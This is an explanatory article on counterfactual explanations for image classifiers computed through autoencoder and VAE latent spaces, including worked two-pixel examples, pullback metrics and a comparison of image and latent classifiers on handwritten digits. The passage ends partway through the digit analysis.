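# Counterfactual explanations in latent space, and whether a classifier trained on autoencoder latents learns what an image classifier learns

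## What a counterfactual explanation is and where a latent space enters

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have to change for a machine-learning classifier to put it in another class. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, took the idea from the philosophy of "what if" statements. In their example, a lender's system refused a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. For an image, the explanation is a second image, such as a chest X-ray redrawn so that the classifier no longer classifies it as showing disease. Comparing the two images should show what the classifier responds to.

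Many counterfactual methods for images compress the image into a short vector of numbers, called a latent code, change the code, and turn it back into an image, instead of editing pixels directly. *CLEAR* (2026), one such method, edits smiles and apparent age in photographs of faces. Some methods also train a second classifier on the codes and explain that one instead of the original. If the second classifier doesn't learn what the original learned from images, the explanation may not apply to the original.

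### One objective, two kinds of result

Let f be an image classifier that gives each image a score for some target class, x the original image and y' the score that the explanation should reach. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, write the usual objective as

x' = the x̃ that minimises L(f(x̃), y') + λ · R(x̃, x)

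L is a classification loss that is small when the score of the candidate x̃ is near the target. R is a distance between x̃ and the original x, and λ is the weight on that distance. If λ is large, the result stays close to x and may not change the decision. Wachter and colleagues instead put the weight on the loss and raise it step by step until the score is close enough to the target.

The choice of distance can change the explanation, even for the same person and the same model. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. The network predicted a below-average result for one student with a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. Under plain squared distance, the search reached an average prediction by raising the grade-point average to 8.4, far off the scale, and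 the exam score to 20.6. When the researchers divided each variable's change by its typical spread in the data, the grade-point average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

On images, the same objective tends to produce adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so slightly or so meaninglessly that people see no new class, although the classifier's output changes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that makes a network misclassify it, and found changes that people can hardly see. Wachter and colleagues remarked that an adversarial example is a counterfactual "by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, agreed that the two are formally equivalent but argued that they differ in the meaning of what changes. For example, income means something to a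 loan applicant in a way that the brightness of one pixel does not.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objected that only adversarial examples have to be misclassified. Suppose a classifier is right about every image that has a true label. A search starting from a 3 could still find a similar-looking 9, which would be a counterfactual, but there would be no adversarial examples because nothing can fool this classifier. The distinction seems sound by definition, but it helps little in practice, because real classifiers make mistakes and the search is good at finding them. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identified conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent, and derived upper bounds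 on the distance between their solutions.

Freiesleben also explains why images are a difficult case. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of roughly 200,000 numbers, and realistic images fill a tiny part of the space of all such arrays. Training images of different classes lie far apart in this space, so the nearest input with a different label is probably in a region without training data, where the classifier's output is unreliable. The common remedy is to search only among the possible outputs of a generative model, which is trained to produce realistic images.

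### Autoencoders and the variational kind

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder E turns an image x into a code z = E(x), and the decoder D turns a code back into an image D(z), the reconstruction. Training minimises a reconstruction loss, commonly the average squared difference between the pixels of x and those of D(E(x)). The code is usually much shorter than the image, so the reconstruction omits some detail, and which detail it omits depends on the loss. Omitting a hairline crack that covers a dozen pixels barely increases a plain reconstruction loss, even if the diagnosis depends on the crack, because the loss doesn't use class labels.

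Nothing in this training keeps the codes together. As *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, points out, they can form isolated clusters with large empty regions between them. A search that wanders into such a region may get an image unlike anything in the training data. The variational autoencoder, or VAE, addresses this. In the standard form that Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, describe, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each coordinate of the code. Training then draws a code at random, z = μ + σ·ε, with ε from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and the decoder has to reconstruct the image from that draw. The objective to maximise is

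E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction; for the usual choice of p, it is a negative squared pixel error plus a constant. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution q for this image is from a standard normal. Subtracting it pulls all codes towards the same central region, which fills the gaps but also makes codes harder to tell apart as they crowd together and overlap. Methods that need a single code per image commonly use the mean μ.

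Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Latent-CF*, compared search over pixels with search over latent codes for a classifier that separates handwritten fours from nines. Plain pixel search changed 96.9% of the pixels, while search in the latent space changed 29.7% with an autoencoder and 29.4% with a VAE. The latent results also scored better on realism, 0.1326 against 0.1048, but that measure scores each pixel separately, so it could favour an image whose pixels are all ordinary but do not together form a digit. Pixel search with the spread-weighted distance of Wachter and colleagues reached 0.1314, so a better distance brought most of that gain without a latent space. Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space*, warn that a search over codes does not guarantee few changes in the input.

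### Which classifier does the explanation describe?

A latent space can enter in three arrangements, and they do not support the same claims.

A latent-space search can still use the image classifier f. The search changes the latent code z, the decoder D turns z into an image, and f scores that image. Latent-CF works this way, and so does the method of Goldwasser and Hooker, which repeatedly moves z in the direction that raises f(D(z)) fastest and stops at the target score. In one of their examples, a 4 becomes a 9 as its left prong curls and extends. If the score crosses the threshold, f assigns the decoded image to the other class. The visible edit may not have caused the whole change in score, however, because encoding and decoding alter an image before the search begins. Goldwasser and Hooker show three faces whose reconstructions already differ from the photographs in profile, eyes or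 hair. The method also doesn't rule out a smaller change that would be enough, because the decoder may be unable to produce it.

In other systems the latent classifier is itself the deployed model. An encoder E turns a scan into a code, and a classifier g turns the code into a diagnosis. Some medical work does this with a diffusion autoencoder, whose decoder D builds the image by removing noise in steps. An edited code z' that changes the output of g is then a counterfactual for the deployed model itself. Doctors, however, look at the decoded image D(z'). If the clinic fed that image back into the system, the encoder would produce E(D(z')), which may differ from z'. When this difference, called the re-encoding error, is large, the system may not give the image the diagnosis that the image is supposed to illustrate.

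In the remaining arrangement, the latent classifier g is a surrogate for f. People want an explanation of f, but they run the search on g, perhaps because g is small and searching over codes takes little compute, and then present the decoded result as an explanation of f. Developers may train g on the same labels as f or distill it from f's outputs. Either way, a change in g's output is evidence about g. To claim that f would decide differently, someone has to run f on the decoded image, and showing that f relies on what changed takes more evidence still. Goldwasser and Hooker had a version of this problem when they compared their results with InterFaceGAN, a face-editing method that fits linear classifiers to latent codes. They conceded that the comparison was uneven, since InterFaceGAN "uses a different classifier".

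Fidelity, the degree to which an explanation or a surrogate matches what the explained model does, is therefore most in doubt when g is used in place of f. *CLEAR* instead applies the word to image quality. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), one measure of fidelity is the share of successful flips that also flip a retrained surrogate model. This measure is a reasonable filter against adversarial examples, but it would also penalise a correct explanation of a quirk that only the original network has.

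Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures a surrogate's fidelity as the average squared difference between its probabilities and those of the model it approximates, over a stated set of inputs. The result depends heavily on which inputs are chosen. Burger trained a network on two-dimensional data, picked 50 points where its probability was close to one half, and fitted a simple logistic model around each. The average squared difference was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.1094 close to the chosen point. These points lie on the decision boundary, which a counterfactual search crosses to get from one class to the other, so fidelity near the boundary also matters for a latent classifier. The numbers themselves do not carry over, because a logistic model has a straight boundary and a more flexible latent classifier may well do better.

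### Where the score change comes from

When g stands in for f, it is possible to split the result into parts exactly. Let z = E(x), let z' be the edited code, and let f and g both report the probability of the target class. Then

f(D(z')) − f(x) = [f(D(z')) − g(z')] + [g(z') − g(z)] + [g(z) − f(D(z))] + [f(D(z)) − f(x)]

The equation holds for any scores, because every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Here is an invented case, with a decision threshold of 0.5:

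| What the classifier scores | Classifier | Score |
|---|---|---|
| original image x | f | 0.20 |
| reconstruction D(z) | f | 0.26 |
| original code z | g | 0.15 |
| edited code z' | g | 0.90 |
| decoded edited image D(z') | f | 0.41 |

The last bracket, f(D(z)) − f(x), is the reconstruction change, the +0.06 by which encoding and decoding the image moved the image classifier's score. The bracket g(z) − f(D(z)) is the surrogate disagreement at the original code, −0.11. The search produced g(z') − g(z) = +0.75, and a method that does not evaluate f after the search will report only this number. The first bracket, f(D(z')) − g(z'), is the surrogate disagreement at the edited code with its sign reversed, −0.49. The four terms add up to a change of +0.21 in the image classifier's score. This was too small to change the image classifier's decision, although the latent classifier's decision changed.

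The harm comes from the change in disagreement between the two codes, from −0.11 to +0.49. If g had been too low by the same amount at both, the disagreements would have cancelled. A search guided by g tends to produce such a change because it moves towards codes where g is high, including codes where g is high by mistake. Good agreement on test images does little to rule this out, since the edited code is not the code of any test image.

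If the image classifier f is used to evaluate the counterfactual, the change in output doesn't depend on the latent classifier g. It is f(D(z')) − f(D(z)) plus the change due to reconstruction. If g is the deployed model, the change to explain is the search result, g(z') − g(z). The extra check is whether g's output stays close to g(z') when z' is decoded to an image and encoded again, giving g(E(D(z'))).

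### Three meanings of "the same"

Saying that f and g have learned the same thing can mean that they assign the same labels, respond to the same changes, or use the same features.

To compare the labels two classifiers assign, we count how often they match on test images. Equal accuracy is not enough, because two classifiers with 2% error each can disagree on as many as 4% of the images. To compare their responses, we have to apply the same edit for both classifiers and measure how far each score moves, as recorded in the brackets above. It is harder to check whether they rely on the same features. Suppose an edit enlarges a tumour and also darkens the stain on the tissue slide. Both scores may rise even though one classifier relies on the tumour and the other on the stain, a shortcut that happens to predict the label in the training data. To distinguish the two classifiers, we need images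 in which tumour and stain vary separately.

Szegedy and colleagues found early on that classifiers with similar accuracy can respond differently to the same adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, two networks trained on pixels had test errors of 1.5–1.6%, and a classifier trained on autoencoder codes had 1.9%. Adversarial examples made for the pixel networks raised the latent classifier's error rate only slightly, to 2–2.7%, while examples made for the latent classifier produced 6.6–9.4% errors in the pixel networks. The two pixel networks also differed from each other, with error rates of 6.6% and 20.3% depending on which network the examples were made for, so the differences are not unique to latent codes. The experiment doesn't establish whether the networks use different features, because a change just large enough to fool one network may be too small to fool another even if both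 rely on the same pen strokes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reviewed such findings and concluded that even classifiers with excellent test results are not learning the concepts that determine the correct label.

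## A two-pixel example of how an encoder changes the nearest counterfactual

With an image of only two pixels, we can work out by hand how an encoder changes a counterfactual explanation. Let the image be x = (x₁, x₂) and let the classifier be linear, with raw score f(x) = w·x + b. A positive score puts the image in one class and a negative score puts it in the other, so the decision boundary is f(x) = 0. The decoder is also linear, D(z) = m + Az, where m is the average image and A gives the change in each pixel when a coordinate of the code z increases by one. We first assume that A is invertible, so the encoder undoes the decoder exactly and loses no information.

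### The shortest change in pixels and in codes

Suppose the image has score s. Changing the pixels by d changes the score by w·d, so the image reaches the boundary when w·d = −s. Many changes do this. Any part of d at right angles to w adds length without moving the score, so the shortest change points along w:

d = −s · w / (wᵀw)

The superscript T marks the transpose, and wᵀw is the squared length of w. Pawelczyk and colleagues derived the same expression for the method of Wachter and colleagues. They also showed that, with a suitable weight on the distance, the expression equals one step of DeepFool, an algorithm for making adversarial examples. For a linear classifier, the plain pixel counterfactual and the adversarial example can therefore be the same image.

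Now let the search run over codes. Changing the code by e changes the image by Ae and the score by wᵀAe. By the same argument, the shortest e that reaches the boundary points along Aᵀw. Decoding it gives

d = −s · AAᵀw / (wᵀAAᵀw)

The two results differ only through the matrix AAᵀ, which usually turns the edit away from w. A natural choice for A is the square root of S, the covariance matrix of the data, which has the variance of each pixel on the diagonal and the covariance between the pixels off it. The codes then have variance 1 in every direction and no correlation, which is a simple version of what the Kullback–Leibler term in a VAE pushes the codes towards. Since AAᵀ = S, the decoded edit is proportional to Sw.

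Suppose S = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], so both pixels have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The square root of S is A = [[0.89, 0.45], [0.45, 0.89]]. Let w = (1, 0), so the classifier uses only the first pixel, and let b and m be zero. The image (1, 1) then has score 1.

| Edit | Change in (x₁, x₂) | Length in pixels | Length in codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| nearest in pixels | (−1, 0) | 1 | 1.67 |
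| nearest in codes | (−1, −0.8) | 1.28 | 1 |

Each edit is the shortest by its own measure, and both lower the score by 1. The second pixel doesn't affect the score, but it falls by 0.8 in the code edit because the decoder changes the two pixels together.

The code edit produces a more realistic image. The pixel edit ends at (0, 1), where the pixels differ by 1, but the standard deviation of that difference in the data is only 0.63. The code edit ends at (0, 0.2), where they differ by 0.2, well within the normal range. Dividing each pixel's change by its spread, as Wachter and colleagues did for the law students, would not help here, because both pixels have the same spread and the realism of the edit depends on their correlation.

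If we take f(D(z)) as the latent classifier, the reconstruction change, the surrogate disagreement and the re-encoding error from the earlier decomposition are all zero. The explanations differ only because distances in latent space differ from distances in pixel space.

Perfect reconstruction doesn't determine the distance either. A decoder with the matrix [[1, 0], [c, 1]] is invertible for every number c, and the formula gives the edit (−1, −c). With c = 0 this is the pixel edit, and with c = −3 the second pixel rises by 3. Every point on the decision boundary is therefore the nearest counterfactual for some lossless linear autoencoder. Constraining the distribution of the codes reduces the range of possible edits, because every A with AAᵀ = S gives the same edit.

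### Neighbours change order

The encoder affects all distances between images, not only distances to the boundary. A pixel step d has length √(dᵀS⁻¹d) in the codes. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which is larger for steps in directions where the data vary less. In the example, the variance is 1.8 along (1, 1), where both pixels brighten, and 0.2 along (1, −1), where one brightens and the other darkens. Pixel steps of length 1 in these directions have latent lengths of 1/√1.8 ≈ 0.75 and 1/√0.2 ≈ 2.24.

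This is enough to reorder neighbours. If one image lies at distance 1 along (1, 1) and another at distance 0.5 along (1, −1), the second is nearer in pixels. In the codes their distances are 0.75 and 1.12, so the first is nearer.

The same stretching can alter what a latent classifier learns. Every linear function of the pixels is also a linear function of the codes, with weights Aᵀw in place of w. Training on codes and training on pixels therefore produce the same classifier if the training problem has a single best solution and no penalty on the weights. But developers often add a penalty on the squared weights, which is wᵀw for the image classifier and wᵀSw for the latent classifier. When w has length 1, the image classifier's penalty is 1 in every direction. The latent classifier's penalty is 1.8 when w points along (1, 1) and 0.2 when it points along (1, −1), so the penalty for using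 the difference between the pixels is one-ninth of the penalty for using their sum. The two classifiers may then weight the pixels differently, even if they are trained with the same labels and the encoder loses no information.

### What the classifier uses and what varies with its score

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call w a filter and Sw a pattern. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from many measurement channels, and a pattern gives how strongly that signal appears in each channel. They proved that each linear filter has exactly one matching pattern if the remaining noise is uncorrelated with the extracted signal. For a single output, the pattern is proportional to each channel's covariance with that output.

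In the decoded edit, Sw is the covariance of each pixel with the score, and wᵀSw is the variance of the score. Their ratio is the slope from regressing each pixel on the score. The decoded edit therefore changes each pixel by the average amount it changes when the score falls by s, whether or not the pixel helps cause that fall.

In the two-pixel example, this added a pixel that the classifier ignores. It can also leave out a channel that the classifier uses, as in an example from Haufe and colleagues. Two classes have average measurements of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the second channel alone contains no information about the class. Within each class, the covariance matrix is [[1.02, −0.30], [−0.30, 0.15]]. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), because the second channel helps to cancel noise in the first, which raises the correlation between the classifier's output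 and the label from 0.83 to 0.92. Multiplying the covariance matrix by (1, 2) gives (0.42, 0). With w = (1, 2) and s = 1, the nearest edit in pixels would be (−0.2, −0.4), while the nearest edit through codes scaled by this covariance would be (−1, 0), which doesn't change the second channel even though it has the larger weight.

Which edit is the better explanation depends on the question. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) tentatively define a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the label. The noise-cancelling channel has none, which makes it a suppressor variable. They analyzed a similar two-feature problem and found that the classifier's gradient gives weight to the suppressor and the pattern does not. Tests that remove or shuffle one feature at a time also give it weight.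 The pattern is right by their definition, but the gradient and the removal tests are right if we want to know what would change the classifier's output, because the classifier does use the suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns that counterfactual explanations may include suppressors, and that changing these in the real world may not affect the outcome people care about.

A similar dispute exists over Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its input features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares a version that changes features independently with one that accounts for their correlations. For linear models, neither is best for every purpose. In a study of gene activity, the version that accounts for correlations recovered more of the true features from a model that used only a few of them. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches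 to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the first version credits only features that the model uses, while the second also credits features correlated with them. A search through whitened codes resembles the second version, so it is reasonable for learning about the data but risky for finding out which of two correlated features a classifier relies on.

Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, applied these formulas to real images. Their linear classifier of codes has weights Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average codes of the two classes and Σ is the covariance of the codes within a class. The nearest edit moves the code in the direction of these weights under ordinary latent distance, and in the direction of Σ times the weights, which is μ₁ − μ₂, under Mahalanobis distance. For a classifier of smiling faces, the researchers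 could not tell apart the images decoded from the two edits. Nearly equal variances in the codes would produce this result.

Moving all the way towards the average code of the other class changed the pixels about six times as much, measured by squared error. The average smiling face looked female, which the researchers took as a sign of possible bias in the classifier. Their other evidence is weak, because the classifier was 89.9% accurate for men and 91.1% accurate for women, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs for men. If more of the smiling faces in the data belong to women, the average smiling face will look female whether or not the classifier uses gender.

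### Nonlinear decoders and the pullback metric

A nonlinear decoder has no single matrix A. For small steps, the Jacobian J replaces it. J is the matrix of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every coordinate of the code, and it differs from one code to the next. *Latent Space Oddity* (Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg, 2017) uses J to measure a small code step e by the change it makes in the image. The squared length of that change is eᵀJᵀJe, and the matrix JᵀJ is called the pullback metric. Adding up the lengths of these small changes along a path gives the path's length. The distance between two codes is then the length of the shortest path between their decoded images along the surface of images that the decoder can produce.

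They found that neighbours change order in real VAEs as well. In a VAE trained on handwritten digits, one code near the boundary between zeros and ones was closer in straight-line distance to a code from the other class than to one from its own class. Measured along the surface, the code from its own class was closer. They also used k-means, a standard clustering method, to group digits without labels. For the digits 0, 1 and 2, the F-score against the true classes rose from 77.6% with straight-line latent distance to 94.3% with the new distance. For 5, 6 and 9, it rose from 64.9% to 81.1%. Besides measuring pixels, the metric has a second term that contributes to this gain by making paths longer where the decoder is uncertain. This keeps clusters apart when a VAE has squeezed the sparsely populated region between them.

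The formula for the edit also has a nonlinear version. In *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024) show that a small gradient step in the codes moves the image along JJᵀ∇f, where ∇f is the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the pixels. This becomes AAᵀw in the linear case. A pixel with zero gradient can therefore still change, as the second pixel did. They also prove that if the data lie close to a lower-dimensional surface and the generative model fits them well, the parts of the step that lead away from the surface shrink towards zero. In a test on points along a helix, with 1,000 successful searches per method, the median distance from the helix was 2.34 after searching in the input space and 0.01 in the latent space.

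In the two-pixel example, this guarantee makes it harder to tell which pixel a classifier uses. If the pixels have correlation r, the decoded edit is (−1, −r) for a classifier that uses only the first pixel and (−r, −1) for one that uses only the second. As r approaches 1, the data shrink to a line and both edits approach (−1, −1). The edits stay on the data but no longer distinguish the two classifiers, even though the classifiers share no feature.

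This applies to an example from Dombrowski and colleagues, in which every circle in a dataset is twice as large as every square. They suggest that a counterfactual would reveal a classifier's reliance on size by enlarging a square. But a generative model trained on this dataset would have no large squares to learn from. An edit that keeps the image close to the training data would more likely turn the small square into a large circle, and the result would look the same whether the classifier relied on shape or size.

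*Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (Pegios, Feragen and colleagues, 2024) instead corrects for the decoder's stretching by multiplying each latent gradient by the inverse of the pullback metric. The path through image space then no longer depends on how the autoencoder arranges its codes. In the two-pixel example, the correction gives (−1, 0) for every value of c, which is the same edit as in pixel space and has the same tendency towards adversarial examples. To keep the search near the data, the method relies on the decoder having few coordinates and on a term that penalizes uncertain regions.

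In their tests on a curved surface with a hole in it, the search corrected with that term avoided the hole. Ordinary latent search ran through it, and so did search with a normalizing flow (an invertible network of the kind Dombrowski and colleagues used). On census records, after 100 steps without further constraints, the corrected search flipped 96% of decisions, compared with 99% for ordinary latent search, but stayed much closer to the training data. Those records have only 13 features, so the result may not extend to images.

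Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, argue that neither approach is adequate for images, because ordinary latent distance ignores the shape of the surface and a pullback of pixel distance, like pixel distance itself, poorly matches what people see. A powerful generator can also produce adversarial examples that lie on the surface of realistic images. Zaher and colleagues therefore measure distance in the internal features of networks trained to resist adversarial examples. Their search starts with a path from the original to a real image of the target class. It shortens the path under this distance, then moves the end of the path back towards the original while keeping the target label.

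In the linear case, all these proposals replace the squared length dᵀd with dᵀGd for some matrix G, which makes the nearest edit proportional to G⁻¹w. Choosing G = S⁻¹ makes it proportional to Sw. Robust features may well be a better choice for people looking at the result. But the edit then depends on how a second network measures similarity as well as on the classifier, so we still can't assume that the classifier uses everything that visibly changes.

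The formula with JJᵀ holds only for a small step. Over a long search J changes, so the total edit is not generally proportional to Sw, and the search may stop at a counterfactual that is not the nearest one. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) gives some evidence that the linear calculation carries over. In VAEs trained on faces and on house numbers, the surfaces had little curvature, and straight lines in the codes were close to shortest paths. But a decoder with little curvature can still stretch some directions more than others. The two-pixel decoder has no curvature, and it stretches one direction three times as much as the other.

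The assumption that the encoder undoes the decoder is less likely to hold. Haselhoff and colleagues point out that their formula depends on it, and add a training loss that penalises re-encoding error. Real encoders also discard information, which causes a different problem.

### A flip confirmed for the wrong reason

Let the label y be +1 or −1, each half of the time. The second pixel always equals y. The first pixel equals 10y in 90% of images and −10y in the other 10%. An encoder that can keep only one pixel gives a better reconstruction by keeping the first, because it varies far more. The covariance between the pixels is 8 and the variance of the first is 100, so the best linear decoder sets the second pixel to 8/100 = 0.08 times the first. The average squared error is then 0.36. Keeping the second pixel instead would give an error of 36, even though that pixel determines the label.

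So z = x₁ and D(z) = (z, 0.08z). An image classifier f trained on the original images can use the sign of the second pixel and be right every time. A latent classifier g can use only the first pixel, so it shares no feature with f and is right 90% of the time.

Both classifiers put the image (10, 1) in the positive class. A search on g might move the code from 10 to −10, which the decoder turns into (−10, −0.8). This flips the latent classifier's decision because the first pixel is now negative, and it flips the image classifier's decision because the decoder has also made the second pixel negative. The second decoded pixel always has the same sign as the first, so the two classifiers agree on 100% of decoded images, compared with 90% of real ones.

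Some methods for photographs check a counterfactual by running the image classifier on the decoded image. Every counterfactual here therefore passes that check if we compare the classifier's decision with its decision on the reconstruction. If we compare it with the decision on the original image, the other 10% of cases fail. For (−10, 1), the image classifier's decision is positive and the latent classifier's is negative. The reconstruction is (−10, −0.8), so encoding and decoding alone flip the image classifier's decision. The counterfactual for g is (10, 0.8), which the image classifier assigns to the same class as the original. A researcher who keeps only images on which the two classifiers agree would miss these failures.

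The picture is also misleading. The image classifier ignores the first pixel, but that pixel changes by 20 between the reconstruction (10, 0.8) and the counterfactual (−10, −0.8), while the second changes by only 1.6. Anyone who looks for the most visible change will wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the first pixel.

Changing one pixel at a time tells the classifiers apart:

| Image | Decision of f | Decision of g, after encoding |
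|---|---|---|
| original (10, 1) | + | + |
| decoded counterfactual (−10, −0.8) | − | − |
| only the first pixel changed (−10, 1) | + | − |
| only the second pixel changed (10, −1) | − | + |

The last two images could come from the test set, because each belongs to the 10% of cases in which the pixels have opposite signs. But the decoder cannot produce them, so no test that uses only decoded images could distinguish f from g.

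Changing one pixel at a time won't always show which pixels a classifier uses. Suppose a third classifier gives the positive label whenever at least one pixel is positive. Starting from (10, 1), changing either pixel alone doesn't change its decision, although it uses both, so the test also has to include joint changes. In photographs, the test has to vary whole features, such as the tumour and the stain in the earlier example. If those features almost never occur apart in the data, the edited images will be unusual, and the classifier's response to them may be poor evidence of how it behaves on ordinary ones.

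A nonlinear decoder would have the same problem. Given only the first pixel and trained on squared error, it would output the average second pixel among images with that code. At z = 10 that average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, the same value as before. A nonlinear encoder could in principle avoid the problem by packing both pixels into one number, with the second as a small adjustment to the first. In a VAE, however, the random noise added to each code during training would tend to blur that adjustment, and losing it would raise the reconstruction loss only slightly. Researchers therefore have to test, for each encoder and task, whether the encoder keeps the feature an image classifier uses.

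## Handwritten digits: classifiers trained on images and on latents compared

In *Clarity*, Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022) trained 50 classifiers on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and 50 on the codes that a VAE produced from those images. They wanted more realistic counterfactuals and were not testing whether the two kinds of classifier learn the same thing. But both kinds had the same architecture and the same labels, so the results are also relevant to that question.

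### Two searches through the same latent space

The researchers started from REVISE, which Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*. Like Latent-CF, REVISE keeps the image classifier f and changes the code z' in small steps to lower

L(f(D(z')), y') + λ · d(x, D(z'))

This is the usual objective with the decoded image D(z') as the candidate, a target class y' in place of a target score, and d as the distance.

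Joshi and colleagues tested REVISE on credit records, and one of their results shows that a decoder can produce impossible data. For a client who the model predicted would default, REVISE generated a counterfactual with a most recent bill of about 2,060 and a highest bill over the past six months of about 1,549. Joshi and colleagues acknowledged that the highest bill can't be lower than the most recent one.

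Theobald and colleagues replaced f with a latent classifier g, which changes the objective to

L(g(z'), y') + λ · d(z, z')

Now g scores the code itself, and d is a distance between codes. The search uses the decoder only at the end, to turn the final code into an image. Computing the gradient without the decoder was up to ten times faster. On digits, the researchers saw little difference between the two distances, so the contrast between the methods probably comes from the classifiers.

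### What was matched and what was not

The VAE's encoder has three convolutional layers and produces a code of 16 numbers. A small head takes this code as input and has two layers of 16 units and an output for each of the ten digits. The image classifier has the same layers from image to output.

| | Image classifier f | Latent classifier g |
|---|---|---|
| Input | image | code of 16 numbers |
| Layers trained on the labels | all | head only |
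| Source of the earlier layers | trained with the head | the VAE's encoder, frozen |
| Test accuracy in the 2022 version | about 99% | about 96% |

The full path from image to label therefore has the same number of parameters in both cases, but in the latent classifier the labels determine only the head's 714 weights and biases. *Clarity* thus compares a classifier f that learns its features from the labels with a classifier g that has to use the features the encoder learned for reconstructing images. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) describes a classifier as learning features and boundaries between classes, and argues that a faithful counterfactual should correspond to both. In those terms, the latent classifier learns only the boundaries from the labels.

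Both kinds of classifier also had adversarial training, which adds deliberately perturbed inputs to the training data. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Mining and Analyzing Astronomical Data* (Theobald, 2023), a doctoral thesis that extends the work, gives the perturbed inputs 15% of the weight in the loss. An image classifier learns from perturbed pixels and a latent classifier from perturbed codes, so adversarial training does not make them resist the same changes.

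### What the searches produced

For every method, the search stopped when the target probability reached 0.99 or after 500 steps. Plain pixel search from a 5 to a 1 produced a noisy image that did not look like any digit. REVISE gave cleaner images, but the 3 it made from a 6 was ambiguous. The 1 it made from a 5 was an arbitrary symbol, though the image classifier scored it as a 1 with a probability of at least 0.99.

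With a single latent classifier, the 6 became a convincing 3 and kept the thickness of the original pen stroke. Changing the 5 to a 1 still produced a blurred, ambiguous image. Training on latents therefore improved the counterfactual images but didn't make them reliable.

Theobald's thesis suggests that the decoder filters out noise. Theobald compared the pixel gradient with the part of it that the decoder's directions can express. Halfway through a search from a 0 to a 9, the decoder removed a large amount of noise around the digit. REVISE and the latent search both use this decoder, so its filtering can't explain why their results differ.

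### Probability along a line between two digits

To find the cause, the researchers took two digits of different classes, encoded them as z₁ and z₂, and moved in a straight line between the codes:

z(t) = (1 − t)z₁ + t·z₂, with t going from 0 to 1

At each point they recorded the probability each classifier assigned to the second digit's class. The latent classifiers scored z(t) directly, and the image classifiers scored the decoded image D(z(t)). They plotted curves for all 50 classifiers of each kind so that the result would not depend on one training run.

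The image classifiers' curves stayed almost flat near 0, then jumped and stayed almost flat near 1. Between the 6 and the 3, they also rose and fell several times. The latent classifiers' curves rose smoothly without falling, though they differed noticeably between classifiers.

The vertical gap between an image classifier's curve and a latent classifier's curve is g(z) − f(D(z)), the surrogate disagreement defined earlier. The experiment measures this disagreement at codes between those of real images, which a counterfactual search has to pass through. It covers only two pairs of digits, and a real search need not follow a straight line.

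### Why an image classifier looks abrupt from the latent space

Theobald and colleagues attribute the curves to how a VAE divides up its latent space. Images of different digits lie far apart in pixel space, so a classifier can put its boundary nearly anywhere in the gaps between them without raising its training loss. A steep change from one class to the other also lowers the loss, so the probability is close to 0 or 1 almost everywhere away from the boundary.

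The VAE uses most of its latent space for images that are common in the training data. It compresses the unrealistic images between classes into thin layers, because hardly any training images have codes there. As a result, when an image classifier's output changes gradually across a wide gap in pixel space, the same change occurs over a very short distance in latent space.

A one-dimensional example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose images lie along a line from 0 to 10, with one class between 0 and 1 and the other between 9 and 10. The two classes are equally common, and 1% of images fall in the gap of width 8 between them. An ideal encoder keeps the order of the images and gives their codes a standard normal distribution. The gap then occupies the central 1% of that distribution, from about −0.0125 to 0.0125.

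| Region | Width among images | Width among codes |
|---|---|---|
| one class, without its outermost 1% of all images | about 1 | about 2.3 |
| gap between the classes | 8 | about 0.025 |

If f rises steadily from 0 to 1 across the gap, its slope is 0.125 in image space and 40 in latent space. The latent slope is 320 times larger because the decoder stretches each unit of latent distance into 320 units of image distance. The pullback metric measures this stretching.

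A latent classifier would need very large weights to match this. A logistic classifier needs a weight of about 175 to go from a probability of 0.1 to 0.9 within 0.025 units of code. With a smaller weight, its probability changes more gradually and is well below 1 for many ordinary images near the boundary.

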